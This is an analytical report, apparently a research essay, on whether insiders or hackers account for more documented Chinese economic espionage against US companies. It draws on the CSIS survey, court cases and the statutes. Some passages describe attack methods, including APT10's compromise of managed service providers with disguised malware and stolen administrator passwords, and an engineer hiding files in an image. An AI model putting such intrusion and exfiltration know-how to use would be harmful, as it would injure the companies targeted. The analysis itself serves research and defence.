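# Insiders and hacking in documented Chinese economic espionage, and what the record implies for AI companies

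## What counts as economic espionage, an insider and an intrusion

Economic espionage is taking a company's secret technical or business information, such as a chip design, a seed line or a radio's source code, to benefit a foreign government. Congress made this a specific federal crime in 1996 with the Economic Espionage Act (EEA), and US officials have long named China as the main offender. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), then the US government's lead office against foreign spying, called Chinese actors "the world's most active and persistent perpetrators". It noted that six of the seven cases that courts decided under the Act in fiscal year 2010 had a link to China.

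There is less agreement about how the information gets out. In a widely cited survey of reported incidents, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington concluded that hacking is "China's preferred mode of espionage". Yet in a study of US trade secret prosecutions, 83.3% of the suspects were insiders, people who already had access to what they took. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because one is based on reported incidents and the other on criminal suspects. Anyone who wants to know which method matters more has to settle some definitions before comparing the numbers.

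### The two offences

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) created two crimes, economic espionage in section 1831 of the federal criminal code and theft of trade secrets in section 1832. Both involve trade secrets, a narrower category than confidential information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable partly because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Confidentiality agreements, locked rooms and limits on who may see a document usually count as reasonable measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

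To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without authorisation, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a "foreign agent". The benefit can be strategic or reputational rather than financial, and prosecutors need not show that anyone actually received it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, which federal judges in the western states can adapt for trial, repeats the statute's definition of an instrumentality as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned steelmaker can therefore qualify, but a private start-up does not qualify merely because it is in China.

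Trade secret theft requires no link to a foreign government, but prosecutors must prove three elements that section 1831 does not contain. They must show that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, that he intended or knew that the owner would suffer some disadvantage, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

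The maximum penalties also differ. The table's figures come from the text of both sections, under the U.S. Code heading *Economic espionage*, except for the individual fine under section 1832. A general sentencing law sets that fine, and the figure comes from the Congressional Research Service.

| Maximum penalty | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Trade secret theft (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
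| Prison | 15 years | 10 years |
| Fine, individual | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Fine, organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A court can exceed these fines if twice the gain or loss from the crime is greater. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximums as completed thefts. In those cases, the information does not have to be a real trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was.

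The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that whether a theft counts as economic espionage can depend on the evidence about who would benefit. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret counts stood. A researcher who counted only convictions under section 1831 would have included Ding in the spring and dropped him in the autumn.

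Neither offence depends on the method used. The acts forbidden in both sections include stealing, sketching, photographing, downloading and sending, whether by an engineer with a thumb drive or a hacker on another continent. Prosecutors can often add charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer crime, but an EEA charge alone does not show how the secret was taken. Anyone compiling a dataset therefore needs rules for assigning a method based on the facts of each case.

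### Insiders, intrusions and thefts that are neither

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the victim's information, such as an employee or a contractor. A recently departed employee also counts if their job gave them the access that made the theft possible. An intrusion, or hack, is unauthorised access to a victim's computers by outsiders. A combined operation is a theft that required both an insider and an intrusion.

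The word "necessary" excludes many cases from being combined operations. If an employee plants malicious software on an office machine so that hackers abroad can reach a server they could not otherwise have reached, that is a combined operation. If the hackers instead trick her into typing her password into a fake login page, the theft is an intrusion, because she did not knowingly take part, even though her account appears in the logs. If an employee copies files and emails them to a buyer, that is an insider theft, however much computing was involved.

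Employees who exceed their computer permissions are harder to classify. CSIS lists Yan Ming Shan, whom it describes as a Chinese employee of a US software firm, as having "gained unauthorized access" to the firm's computer system in an attempt to take technology back to China. Despite the phrase "unauthorized access", this is insider theft under the definitions here, because his job gave him the opportunity and no outsider broke in. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, however, used the term "cyber collection" both for intrusions by foreign intelligence services and for a corporate insider's download onto a thumb drive at a foreign rival's request. By that usage, nearly any modern theft of documents is "cyber", so a high share of cyber cases is little evidence of how many of the thieves were outsiders.

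Another awkward case is the rival firm that hires away engineers. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had struggled for years to match Motorola's digital models. According to Judge Hamilton's appeals court opinion in *Motorola Sols., Inc. v. Hytera Commc'ns Corp* (2024), Hytera's chief executive approached a Motorola engineer in Malaysia in 2007 and offered him 600,000 shares, later worth about $2.5 million. The engineer joined Hytera and helped recruit two colleagues. One of them kept his Motorola job while secretly on Hytera's payroll, and downloaded over a hundred documents in answer to specific requests from Hytera. Together, the two recruits took more than 10,000 technical documents. Motorola's minor coding errors later appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's code.

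Hytera, an outside company, was behind the plan to take Motorola's files, but this was still an insider theft because the people who copied the files had genuine Motorola access at the time. In *Chinese Telecommunications Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois announced that Hytera had admitted conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The plea did not involve the crime of economic espionage.

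Hiring a rival's engineers is not in itself illegal, and they bring much of what they know with them. The Justice Department has argued that memorising a trade secret can amount to theft, but it accepts that the Economic Espionage Act does not cover people who only use lawfully developed knowledge and skill. Cases based on memorisation are hard to bring without tangible evidence of copying. Any count of insiders will therefore miss some transfers of know-how.

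Other thefts involve neither an insider nor an intrusion. CSIS lists six Chinese nationals who conspired to steal seed technology from DuPont, Monsanto and LG Seeds for a competing Chinese firm. According to prosecutors, members of the group dug seed out of company fields. They had no legitimate access to the seed and did not need a computer to get it. The indictment of the telecommunications company Huawei alleged that someone working for it slipped into a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph circuits in secret, according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026). Such thefts need their own category, "outsider without intrusion". A dataset that offers only "insider" and "hacker" will either drop them or misclassify them, and counting every theft without hacking as insider theft would overstate the number of insiders.

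### Who acts on the Chinese side

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. It recruits people and directs hackers, and its provincial branches run their own operations. Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu province branch, tried to recruit experts from American aviation companies, often under the guise of inviting them to speak at a university. A US jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage.

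The best-known hacking unit in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is Unit 61398. In 2013, security researchers linked it to intrusions against 115 US victims since 2006. The Justice Department indicted members of the unit in 2014.

Companies also steal for themselves, as Hytera did. A Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei in November 2026 of conspiring to steal trade secrets, in a case with no human defendants (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and Huawei plans to appeal the convictions.

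Finally, some individuals act for themselves. CSIS includes a married couple, both scientists at an American drug company, who pleaded guilty in 2022 to charges over their efforts to gather confidential mRNA research. They wanted it for the husband's own competing laboratory work in China.

Among incidents where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 49% directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% private Chinese citizens, and 10% non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. These incidents include military and political spying as well as commercial spying. CSIS has no separate category for companies, so it is unclear where a theft like Hytera's belongs.

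The boundaries between these actors are often unclear. Boyusec, an internet security firm whose hackers broke into three companies' networks, had ties to the MSS. Fei Ye and Ming Zhong, who stole microprocessor secrets from two American firms, planned to build chips through their own company and share the profits with the city of Hangzhou and Zhejiang province.

Public counts generally use "for China" to cover all four kinds of actor. The phrase describes where the information went, or was meant to go, and does not establish that anyone in Beijing ordered the theft. So broad a label is practical because who gave the order is often the hardest fact to establish. In 2011 the US intelligence community could not identify a state sponsor for many of the intrusions that companies had traced to China, and the Ding ruling shows the same difficulty in an insider case. But the label also combines an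 intelligence officer's operation and a scientist's private ambition in one total, although a company would defend itself against them in quite different ways.

### Entries, cases and campaigns

An entry is one line in a dataset, a case is one prosecution, and a campaign is a series of intrusions by one group against many victims. An insider usually steals from one employer, or occasionally two, so the numbers of entries, cases and victims tend to be similar for insider thefts but can differ greatly for intrusions.

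In a hypothetical year, one group of hackers breaks into 45 firms, and one employee at each of 15 other firms copies files for a Chinese competitor. Prosecutors charge all 15 employees and two of the hackers.

| What the researcher counts | Intrusion | Insider | Insider share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns and separate thefts | 1 | 15 | 94% |
| Victim firms | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| People charged | 2 | 15 | 88% |

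Every row describes the same events. A researcher who counts the campaign once will report that insiders dominate, while one who counts each victim will report that hacking is three times as common. With one campaign against 45 firms, this reversal occurs for any number of insider thefts from 2 to 44, not just 15.

Some single entries in the CSIS dataset cover dozens of victims. One from December 2018 covers the theft of data from more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies, one from October 2011 covers at least 48 chemical and defence companies, and one from August 2011 covers 72 entities. Each adds as much to the total as a case involving one engineer. Double counting can also inflate the total. Another December 2018 entry, on a 12-year campaign tied to the indictment of two hackers, appears to overlap with the one on the theft from more than 45 companies and agencies.

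Prosecutions are also hard to count, because a case can collapse long after the theft has been recorded. CSIS has a single entry from January 2011 for an attempt by the Pangang Group, a Chinese company, and a man named Walter Liew to steal DuPont's titanium dioxide technology. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that the Justice Department abandoned its 15-year-old case against the Chinese companies in July 2026, a few days into the trial. The companies still belong in a list of reported incidents or indictments, but not in a list of corporate convictions.

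## The case that hacking is the main method

Two arguments support the view that China steals mainly by hacking. First, nearly half of the Chinese espionage incidents that CSIS collected involved hacking. Second, one group of hackers can break into dozens of companies, while an employee can usually steal only from their employer.

### What CSIS counted

CSIS listed 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and February 2023. Of the incidents where it could identify the actor and the intent, 46% involved cyber espionage, usually by actors affiliated with the Chinese state. Of those same incidents, 54% targeted commercial technology, 29% targeted military technology, and 17% targeted information on civilian agencies or politicians.

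In the CSIS data, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees. That is consistent with a state that runs its own hackers, but CSIS does not say how many of these employees were hackers. Some, such as Yanjun Xu, recruited people instead.

CSIS also reports 104 cyber incidents "in the last ten years" and lists them in an appendix. The time span is probably a mistake. The appendix runs from 2003 to December 2022, and only 70 of its 105 lines are dated 2013 or later. Since 104 is also 46% of 224, it looks like the total for the whole period. Taking "ten years" literally would overstate the recent pace of hacking by about half.

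The CSIS survey deliberately excludes espionage against other countries and against US firms or people in China. It also excludes more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that US companies brought against Chinese entities, and attempts to smuggle controlled goods, although a few export cases do appear.

The lawsuits matter most here. Many intellectual property disputes have nothing to do with spying, so CSIS had good reason not to add them all. But some do concern stolen secrets, such as Motorola's suit against Hytera, in which employees took the files. If one in ten of the 1,200 suits involved theft by an employee, adding those 120 cases would cut the hacking share from 46% to 30%. The one in ten is only an illustration, but it shows how much the hacking share depends on what CSIS chose to count.

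CSIS calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like" and probably incomplete. It also warns that its categories overlap, because many incidents yielded information of both commercial and military value. The rise in incidents after 2009 could reflect more spying or more reporting, and the sharp dip after a 2015 US-China agreement to restrict commercial espionage could likewise reflect a drop in either.

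An earlier edition, the *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, listed 152 incidents up to November 2020 and gave no figure for hacking. Commercial technology accounted for 48% of incidents and military technology for 38%. Chinese military or government employees were the actors in 45%, private Chinese citizens in 30% and non-Chinese actors in 33%. The actor percentages add up to 108%, so some incidents presumably fell into two groups.

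The non-Chinese share is only 10% in the current edition, down from a third in the earlier one. Applied to all incidents, those shares give about 22 of 224 now and about 50 of 152 before. Unless CSIS could identify the actors in far fewer cases the first time, it must have reclassified some incidents. The drop is therefore poor evidence that China now recruits fewer Americans.

### One campaign, many companies

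The argument from reach does not depend on these percentages. Its best example is APT10 (Advanced Persistent Threat 10), security researchers' name for a Chinese hacking group. US prosecutors charged two alleged members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, in December 2018. Both worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* (2018). The account that follows is the prosecutors' allegation.

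From about 2006, the group broke into the computers of more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies in at least 12 states. It took hundreds of gigabytes of data on subjects such as satellites, computer processors and oil drilling.

From about 2014, the group reached its targets more efficiently by hacking managed service providers. These companies run other businesses' computer systems remotely, and their administrators can log in to clients' networks. The hackers planted malicious software, disguised as ordinary operating system files, on a provider's machines and used it to steal administrators' passwords. With those passwords they entered the clients' networks, packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives, and passed it through other compromised computers before sending it out. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a global bank, a biotechnology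 firm and a mining company.

To get the same data from insiders, the ministry would have needed a willing employee at each client, or one very well-placed administrator at the provider. Those insiders would also have risked arrest in the countries where they worked, whereas Zhu and Zhang lived in China.

Other groups worked on a similar scale. In *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage*, Jensen (2023) told a House subcommittee about Operation CuckooBees, a multiyear campaign that is estimated to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from multinational companies. He linked it to APT41. US prosecutors had charged alleged members of that group in 2020 over attacks on more than 100 companies. According to CSIS's account of a separate set of charges, two other men hacked for 11 years. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State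 Security Charged* (2020) alleged that they worked with the Guangdong branch of the Ministry of State Security and also hacked for personal profit.

But a long list of victims can overstate how much was stolen, because hackers can get into a network without taking anything valuable. The Justice Department listed information stolen from 15 companies and two NASA centres in APT10's first campaign, but for more than 25 other technology companies it reported only that the hackers had gained access. Still, 15 companies is far more than one employee could normally steal from.

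Prosecutors charged Zhu and Zhang with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. They brought no charge under the Economic Espionage Act. A count of prosecutions under that law would therefore miss one of the largest known campaigns against American technology.

### What the 46% includes

The 46% is a share of all the espionage in the survey, whatever the target. The hacking entries include the theft of personal data on about 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem, break-ins at the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns, and the theft of nuclear weapons test data from a naval base. These cases provide little evidence of how China obtains a company's designs.

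Some entries in the appendix on cyber espionage are closer to ordinary crime, including the theft of at least $20 million in Covid relief funds, ransomware attacks on gambling companies, and fraudulent bank transfers from small businesses.

We also can't work out hacking's share of the commercial technology incidents from the percentages CSIS published. CSIS reports that 46% of incidents involved hacking and 54% sought commercial technology, but not how many did both. The overlap could be anything from none of the incidents to all of the hacking ones, so hacking could account for anywhere from 0% to 85% of the commercial incidents (46 divided by 54). The list does include commercial hacks, so the share is above zero, but the percentages alone don't narrow the range much further.

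A second dataset, the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, counts state-linked cyber campaigns and gives a rough idea of how much Chinese hacking is aimed at companies. According to Jensen, a senior fellow at CSIS, it attributes 90 espionage campaigns to China between 2000 and 2020, 30% more than to Russia. Only 32 of the 90 (36%) targeted private entities. The most frequent targets were information technology (seven campaigns), healthcare (five) and energy (four).

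Even some of the 32 may not have been after technology, since a hospital's network also holds patient records. The dataset covers only cyber operations, so it cannot show whether hackers or insiders steal more.

Sorting by target is difficult even for a single group. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* (2024) described hackers in the group APT31 who targeted critics of China, American politicians and American businesses. A dataset with one entry for such a group would have to list several targets or leave some out.

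### The GE engineer who became "Chinese hackers"

The survey also contains errors, most clearly in its entries on turbine technology from General Electric (GE). An entry for July 2018 names a "Xiaqing Zhang" who conspired to steal trade secrets from GE. Another, for April 2019, reads: "Chinese hackers stole General Electric's trade secrets concerning jet engine turbine technologies."

Both entries describe the same insider. The earlier edition's endnotes cite a Justice Department source for each. *New York Man Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets* (2018) covers the arrest of Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE engineer. *Former GE Engineer and Chinese Businessman Charged with Economic Espionage* (2019) covers the indictment of Zheng and his business partner, Zhaoxi Zhang. The July entry seems to combine the two men's names.

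Zheng joined GE's power division in 2008 and developed seals for its steam turbines in Schenectady, New York. According to appeals court judge William Nardini's opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), Zheng and his nephew Zhang founded a company in China in 2016 to make turbine seals. The next year, Zheng emailed Zhang GE files on seals and the rigs for testing them, and told him to delete everything after downloading it.

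The FBI came across Zheng by chance, when agents on an unrelated case learned that he had given a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI alerted GE, whose investigators found more than 400 encrypted files on his work computer and secretly installed monitoring software. On 5 July 2018 the software recorded him encrypting 40 files and hiding them inside a picture of a sunrise. He emailed the picture to his personal account with the subject line "nice view" and left for China the next day. The FBI arrested him on 1 August, after he returned.

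Zheng copied files that his job allowed him to open, and nobody broke into GE's network. In March 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, but on 11 other counts it either acquitted him or failed to agree, according to the Justice Department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* (2023). He received 24 months in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2024.

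It is unclear why CSIS attributed the theft to hackers, but the hidden files may have encouraged the mistake. In *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?*, Behr (2018) had already called Zheng's computer a battleground in an "industrial cyber war".

Several other lines in the cyber appendix do not belong there. One concerns two Chinese nationals whom prosecutors charged with laundering cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers, which is not Chinese espionage. Two more are thefts with no mention of hacking, one by Janice Capener from an irrigation company and one by Fei Ye and Ming Zhong from two technology firms. Another records only a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson's reply to an American accusation.

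Correcting the misclassified cases barely changes hacking's share of the incidents. If we delete the second GE entry and the laundering case, and move Capener, Ye and Zhong out of the hacking category, 100 of the remaining 222 incidents are hacking, or 45%.

Repeated entries are more of a problem. The survey has two nearly identical entries, dated 2005 and 2006, on a break-in at NASA networks, and two on the same 23 gas pipeline companies. Two entries for July 2021 seem to describe one indictment, which the Justice Department announced in *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* (2021). Hacking is particularly prone to this because each announcement about a campaign can look like a new incident. A security firm may report the campaign first, a government agency may issue a warning later, and prosecutors may bring charges years after that.

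### A recount of the 2018 entries

The survey has 20 entries dated 2018, few enough to check one by one. Going by their wording, 11 describe hacking or electronic eavesdropping and nine describe human methods, which gives hacking an initial share of 55%.

The recount includes an entry only if the target was a company's technical or business information. Attempts count the same as completed thefts. A campaign counts once, however many entries describe it. If the facts of a case conflict with its apparent method, the recount classifies it by the facts.

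| Month | Incident | Method | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yi-Chi Shih and an associate: chip company's secrets | Human | Keep, but reclassify as hacking |
| January | Navy contractor: submarine and missile data | Hacking | Drop: military secrets |
| March | Defence and engineering firms with South China Sea ties | Hacking | Keep |
| April | Yanjun Xu: recruitment of aviation experts | Human | Keep |
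| April | Satellite, telecom and defence organisations | Hacking | Drop: interception |
| June | Former defence intelligence officer | Human | Drop: government secrets |
| June | Satellite, telecom and defence organisations | Hacking | Merge with April |
| July | GE turbine files | Human | Keep |
| July | Apple self-driving car files | Human | Keep |
| September | Starwood hotel guests' data | Hacking | Drop: personal data |
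| September | Ji Chaoqun: background on engineers | Human | Drop: personal data |
| October | Aerospace companies | Hacking | Keep |
| October | President Trump's phone calls | Hacking | Drop: political |
| November | Micron memory chips | Human | Keep |
| November | Coatings from two companies | Human | Keep |
| December | Navy contractors: ship and missile data | Hacking | Drop: military secrets |
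| December | Phillips 66 trade secrets | Human | Keep |
| December | APT10: service providers | Hacking | Keep |
| December | APT10: 12-year campaign | Hacking | Merge with the other APT10 entries |
| December | APT10: more than 45 companies and agencies | Hacking | Keep |

The three APT10 entries count as two. All three come from one indictment, and SecurityWeek reported that the allied governments' accusation in December 2018 concerned the same group. But in that indictment, the Justice Department described "at least two" campaigns, one against technology companies and one through service providers.

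The satellite entries for April and June have almost the same wording and appear to describe the same campaign, which the security firm Symantec reported that June. *China-based campaign breached satellite, defense companies* (Menn, 2018) reported that the hackers' aim appeared to be national espionage, such as intercepting military and civilian communications. A campaign with that aim fits poorly in a count of stolen company technology.

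Yi-Chi Shih's case resembles insider theft, but Shih did not work for the chip company. According to the Justice Department, an associate posed as a customer to get access to the company's web portal, which Shih then used. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to gain unauthorised access to a protected computer, among other crimes. The case therefore belongs with hacking, although the method was closer to a con.

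| Running count | Hacking | Human | Hacking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2018 entries | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| After dropping personal data, politics and government secrets | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| After merging repeats | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| After dropping military secrets and interception | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| After reclassifying the Shih case | 5 | 6 | 45% |

The final figure is almost the same as CSIS's 46% only by coincidence. With only 11 thefts left, each accounts for nine percentage points, and other reasonable choices would give a different answer. Keeping the military secrets and the satellite campaign would raise the share to 57%. Counting APT10 once, dropping the vague March entry and keeping Shih's case in the human column would lower it to 22%. The October aerospace entry is also debatable, because prosecutors charged recruited insiders as well as hackers.

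The earlier edition had 14 entries for 2018, five on hacking and nine on human methods, so hacking's share was 36%. The current edition has the same 14 plus six more, all on hacking. Two of the six are the repeats in the table, and a third is the aerospace case, which the earlier edition had apparently listed under May 2015. Only the other three incidents were new to the list, and they alone would have raised the share to 47%. The rest of the rise, to 55%, comes from how CSIS updated and dated its entries.

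### What the survey still supports

After these corrections, the survey is still good evidence that hacking is a major way of stealing company technology. Even in the strict recount, hackers were behind about as many separate thefts or campaigns in the 2018 list as people using human methods. But the survey does not show that hacking accounts for most of these thefts, because the result depends heavily on how a few entries are treated.

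Hacking has a clearer lead if we count victims. APT10 took information from at least 15 companies in its first campaign alone. The six human cases in the final count involved six identified victim companies, plus the aviation firms whose experts Xu tried to recruit.

That comparison somewhat understates insider theft, though. CSIS dated the APT10 entries to December 2018, when prosecutors announced the charges, but the break-ins had begun around 2006. The GE and coatings thefts both took place in 2017 and 2018. A fair comparison would cover 12 years of both hacking and insider theft.

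The word "preferred" is harder to justify, because incident counts cover only what investigators found and cannot show which method Chinese agencies would choose if both hacking and insiders were available. The ministry that worked with APT10 in Tianjin also sent Xu to recruit aviation experts, and Jensen told Congress that Chinese hackers work alongside human spy networks.

The survey also stops in February 2023, so it cannot show whether the balance has changed since. Chinese hacking cases have continued. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and employees of i-Soon, an ostensibly private hacking contractor.

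## The case that insiders are the main method

US court records suggest the opposite of the CSIS survey. In most trade secret cases that prosecutors win, the thief had worked for the victim. One analyst who has collected hundreds of Chinese espionage cases also ranks company employees first, and a recent think tank report argues that insiders do the most damage.

### Who US courts convict

Brian Johnson, Christopher Kierkus and Patrick Gerkin, criminal justice researchers at Grand Valley State University, studied all 102 successful US trade secret prosecutions from 1996 to 2014. In *The Usual Suspects*, an ASIS International article for security managers, they reported that 83.3% of the suspects were insiders.

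Counting one main suspect per case, 85 of the 102 suspects were insiders. Of these insiders, 71.8% still worked for the victim when prosecutors indicted them. Another 22.4% had stolen while they were employees but left before anyone noticed. The remaining 5.9% were contractors or subcontractors with legitimate access.

Most of the thefts were simple. A bartender in the staff dining room at MasterCard's headquarters collected confidential binders and CD-ROMs and offered to sell them to Visa, which called the FBI. Two engineers from a Goodyear supplier photographed machinery with a phone when they were left alone in a Goodyear factory. About two-thirds of the insiders acted alone. This is a good reason to expect insider theft to be common, because someone who can already open a file needs no malware and often no accomplice.

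The other 17 or so suspects were outsiders, but most of them were probably not hackers. About 29% of these outsiders were friends or relatives of employees and used that connection to get the secrets. Another 24% worked for a rival company, and the researchers called 39% "true spies". Some rivals' staff did hack. For example, Robert McKimmey, chief technology officer of Business Engine Software, used 15 employees' passwords to download more than 1,000 files from a competitor's network over ten months. But even if every outsider except the friends and relatives was a hacker, hackers would account for at most about 12 of the 102 cases.

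The sample overrepresents insiders, though, because it contains only successful prosecutions. A Chinese officer who hacks from Shanghai and never travels to a country that would extradite him will not face an American court. The sample would therefore omit the members of Unit 61398 whom the Justice Department indicted in 2014, however many companies they stole from.

The 83.3% also comes from a small base of cases. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) reported about 124 prosecutions in the law's first 16 years, fewer than eight a year. The percentage covers thefts for anyone's benefit, not just China's. One of the insiders, Ketankumar Maniar, downloaded a syringe maker's files because he hoped they would help him find work in India.

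### How many of them stole for China

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) recorded who stood to benefit from the alleged thefts in 190 cases against 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, led the research jointly with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that campaigns against discrimination. Prosecutors accused 46% of the defendants of stealing for people or entities in China, 42% for American ones and 1% for Russian ones.

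The Chinese share was lower in an earlier version of the study, Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), which covered 136 cases up to July 2015. In that version, 34% of the alleged thefts were for China and 48% were for American companies or people. The later study also covers the first two years of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's drive against China-linked theft, and this may explain part of the rise.

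Kim drew his cases from court filings because prosecutors do not publicise all cases equally. In the 2021 study, the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of the defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. A dataset built from press releases will therefore tend to overstate China's share of trade secret theft.

Together, Kim's figures and those from Johnson, Kierkus and Gerkin suggest that insiders were more than half of those successfully prosecuted for stealing secrets for China. The estimate needs both sets because Kim's does not show how the defendants got the secrets, and the other does not show who benefited. If China's share of the 102 successful prosecutions was 34%, as in Kim's earlier study, about 35 of them were for China. Even if all 17 outsiders were among those 35, the other 18, just over half, would be insiders. The true share must be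 higher, since at least one of the outsiders, McKimmey, stole for an American company.

The minimum share for insiders is higher in a smaller collection, The Cipher Brief's *Trade Secret Theft Trends*, which covers 22 criminal cases decided between 2010 and 2016. In 15 of them (68%), the theft benefited a company in China. Current employees committed the theft in 55% of the 22 cases and former employees in 27%, or 18 cases in total. Contractors, vendors and remote hackers committed the other four. Even if all four were for China, current and former employees would account for 11 of the 15, or 73%. The author does not explain how the 22 cases were selected, so this is supporting evidence at best.

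"For China" in these figures usually means for a Chinese company or for the thief's own venture there. Prosecutors charged only 31 of the 276 defendants in Kim's data with economic espionage. Ritti (2026) concluded from nearly three decades of cases, in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, that the link to a foreign government is hard to prove. In August 2026 Congress was considering changing the law's wording.

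### Charges that fail

Kim mainly examined whether the Justice Department treats defendants of Asian descent unfairly. He inferred ethnicity from names and looked at how each case ended. He classed defendants as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped all charges, or they were convicted only of a minor offence such as making false statements to investigators. In the 2021 study, 26% of defendants with Asian names fell into this group, compared with 11% of those with Western names.

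A failed case does not prove innocence, as Kim acknowledges. Prosecutors may drop charges because a judge has excluded key evidence, or in return for testimony against someone else. But some of the accusations were wrong. In 2015 armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, who chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia, for allegedly sending China the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The blueprints he had sent were for a different, patented device that anyone could look up, and prosecutors dropped the case.

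Kim suggests that prosecutors sometimes file charges too early. They may read ambiguous evidence as proof of guilt because the suspect fits their image of a spy, or they may fear that the suspect will flee to China. According to *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a brief from SCCEI, Stanford's research centre on China's economy, the stock market reacted much less to an alleged theft when the defendants were of Chinese descent. Investors may have doubted those cases, but they could equally have thought the secrets less valuable.

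Because of these failures, a dataset built on charges may include insider thefts that never happened. At the rate Kim found for defendants with Asian names, about 26 of every 100 accused insiders would never have been proven guilty of a serious charge.

Courts rarely test hacking charges because hackers in China seldom appear before them, whereas insiders often live in the United States, so courts examine the evidence against them. Kim had to exclude 17 defendants, all but one of Chinese descent, because prosecutors had charged them publicly while they were abroad and no court proceedings had followed. If a researcher removes the failed insider cases but keeps every untested hacking charge, the insider share will be too low. Counting accusations and convictions separately for both methods would be fairer.

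### A collection of 900 cases

Nicholas Eftimiades, who spent 34 years in the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, has built one of the largest public collections of Chinese espionage cases. In 2018 he described 274 cases since 2000 in The Diplomat (*Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US*). He had 855 by February 2025 (Cooper, *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil*, 2025) and about 900 two months later (SpyCast, *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases*, 2025).

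His definition of espionage includes traditional spying on governments, illegal exports and covert political influence, as well as theft from companies. In the 2018 collection, illegal exports of military and dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) made up 54% of the cases against the United States, and economic espionage 23.5%.

The breakdowns of these cases that Eftimiades gives in these articles do not separate insiders from hackers. In 2018 he sorted the cases by legal category, by the Chinese organisation behind them and by how well the spies hid their activity. In 54 cases the spies made no real attempt to hide it, using their true names and ordinary email or phone calls. Only 27 cases involved more sophisticated methods, such as custom software for secret messages.

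His 2025 breakdown was again by organisation. The Ministry of State Security accounted for half of the cases and the People's Liberation Army for almost 30%. Both recruit people and direct hackers, so these shares are weak evidence about method.

Eftimiades (2020) wrote in *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* that the predominant Chinese technique is to use company employees to get at restricted technology and trade secrets. He had analysed 595 cases by then, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he gave no percentage, and he may have been comparing ways of running human spies rather than spies with hackers. He also did not know whether his 595 cases were 90% of the total or only 10%.

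ClearanceJobs' *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026) makes a similar claim, describing state espionage in 2025 as "defined by insider betrayals and unconventional recruitment tactics". This is even weaker evidence, because its examples include US Navy personnel and a soldier, who had military secrets to sell rather than a company's designs.

### Do insiders do more damage?

Insiders could matter more than hackers without carrying out more thefts, if each of their thefts does more harm. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay 2025) calls insiders "the most damaging vector". Darren Tromblay, a former US intelligence analyst, wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

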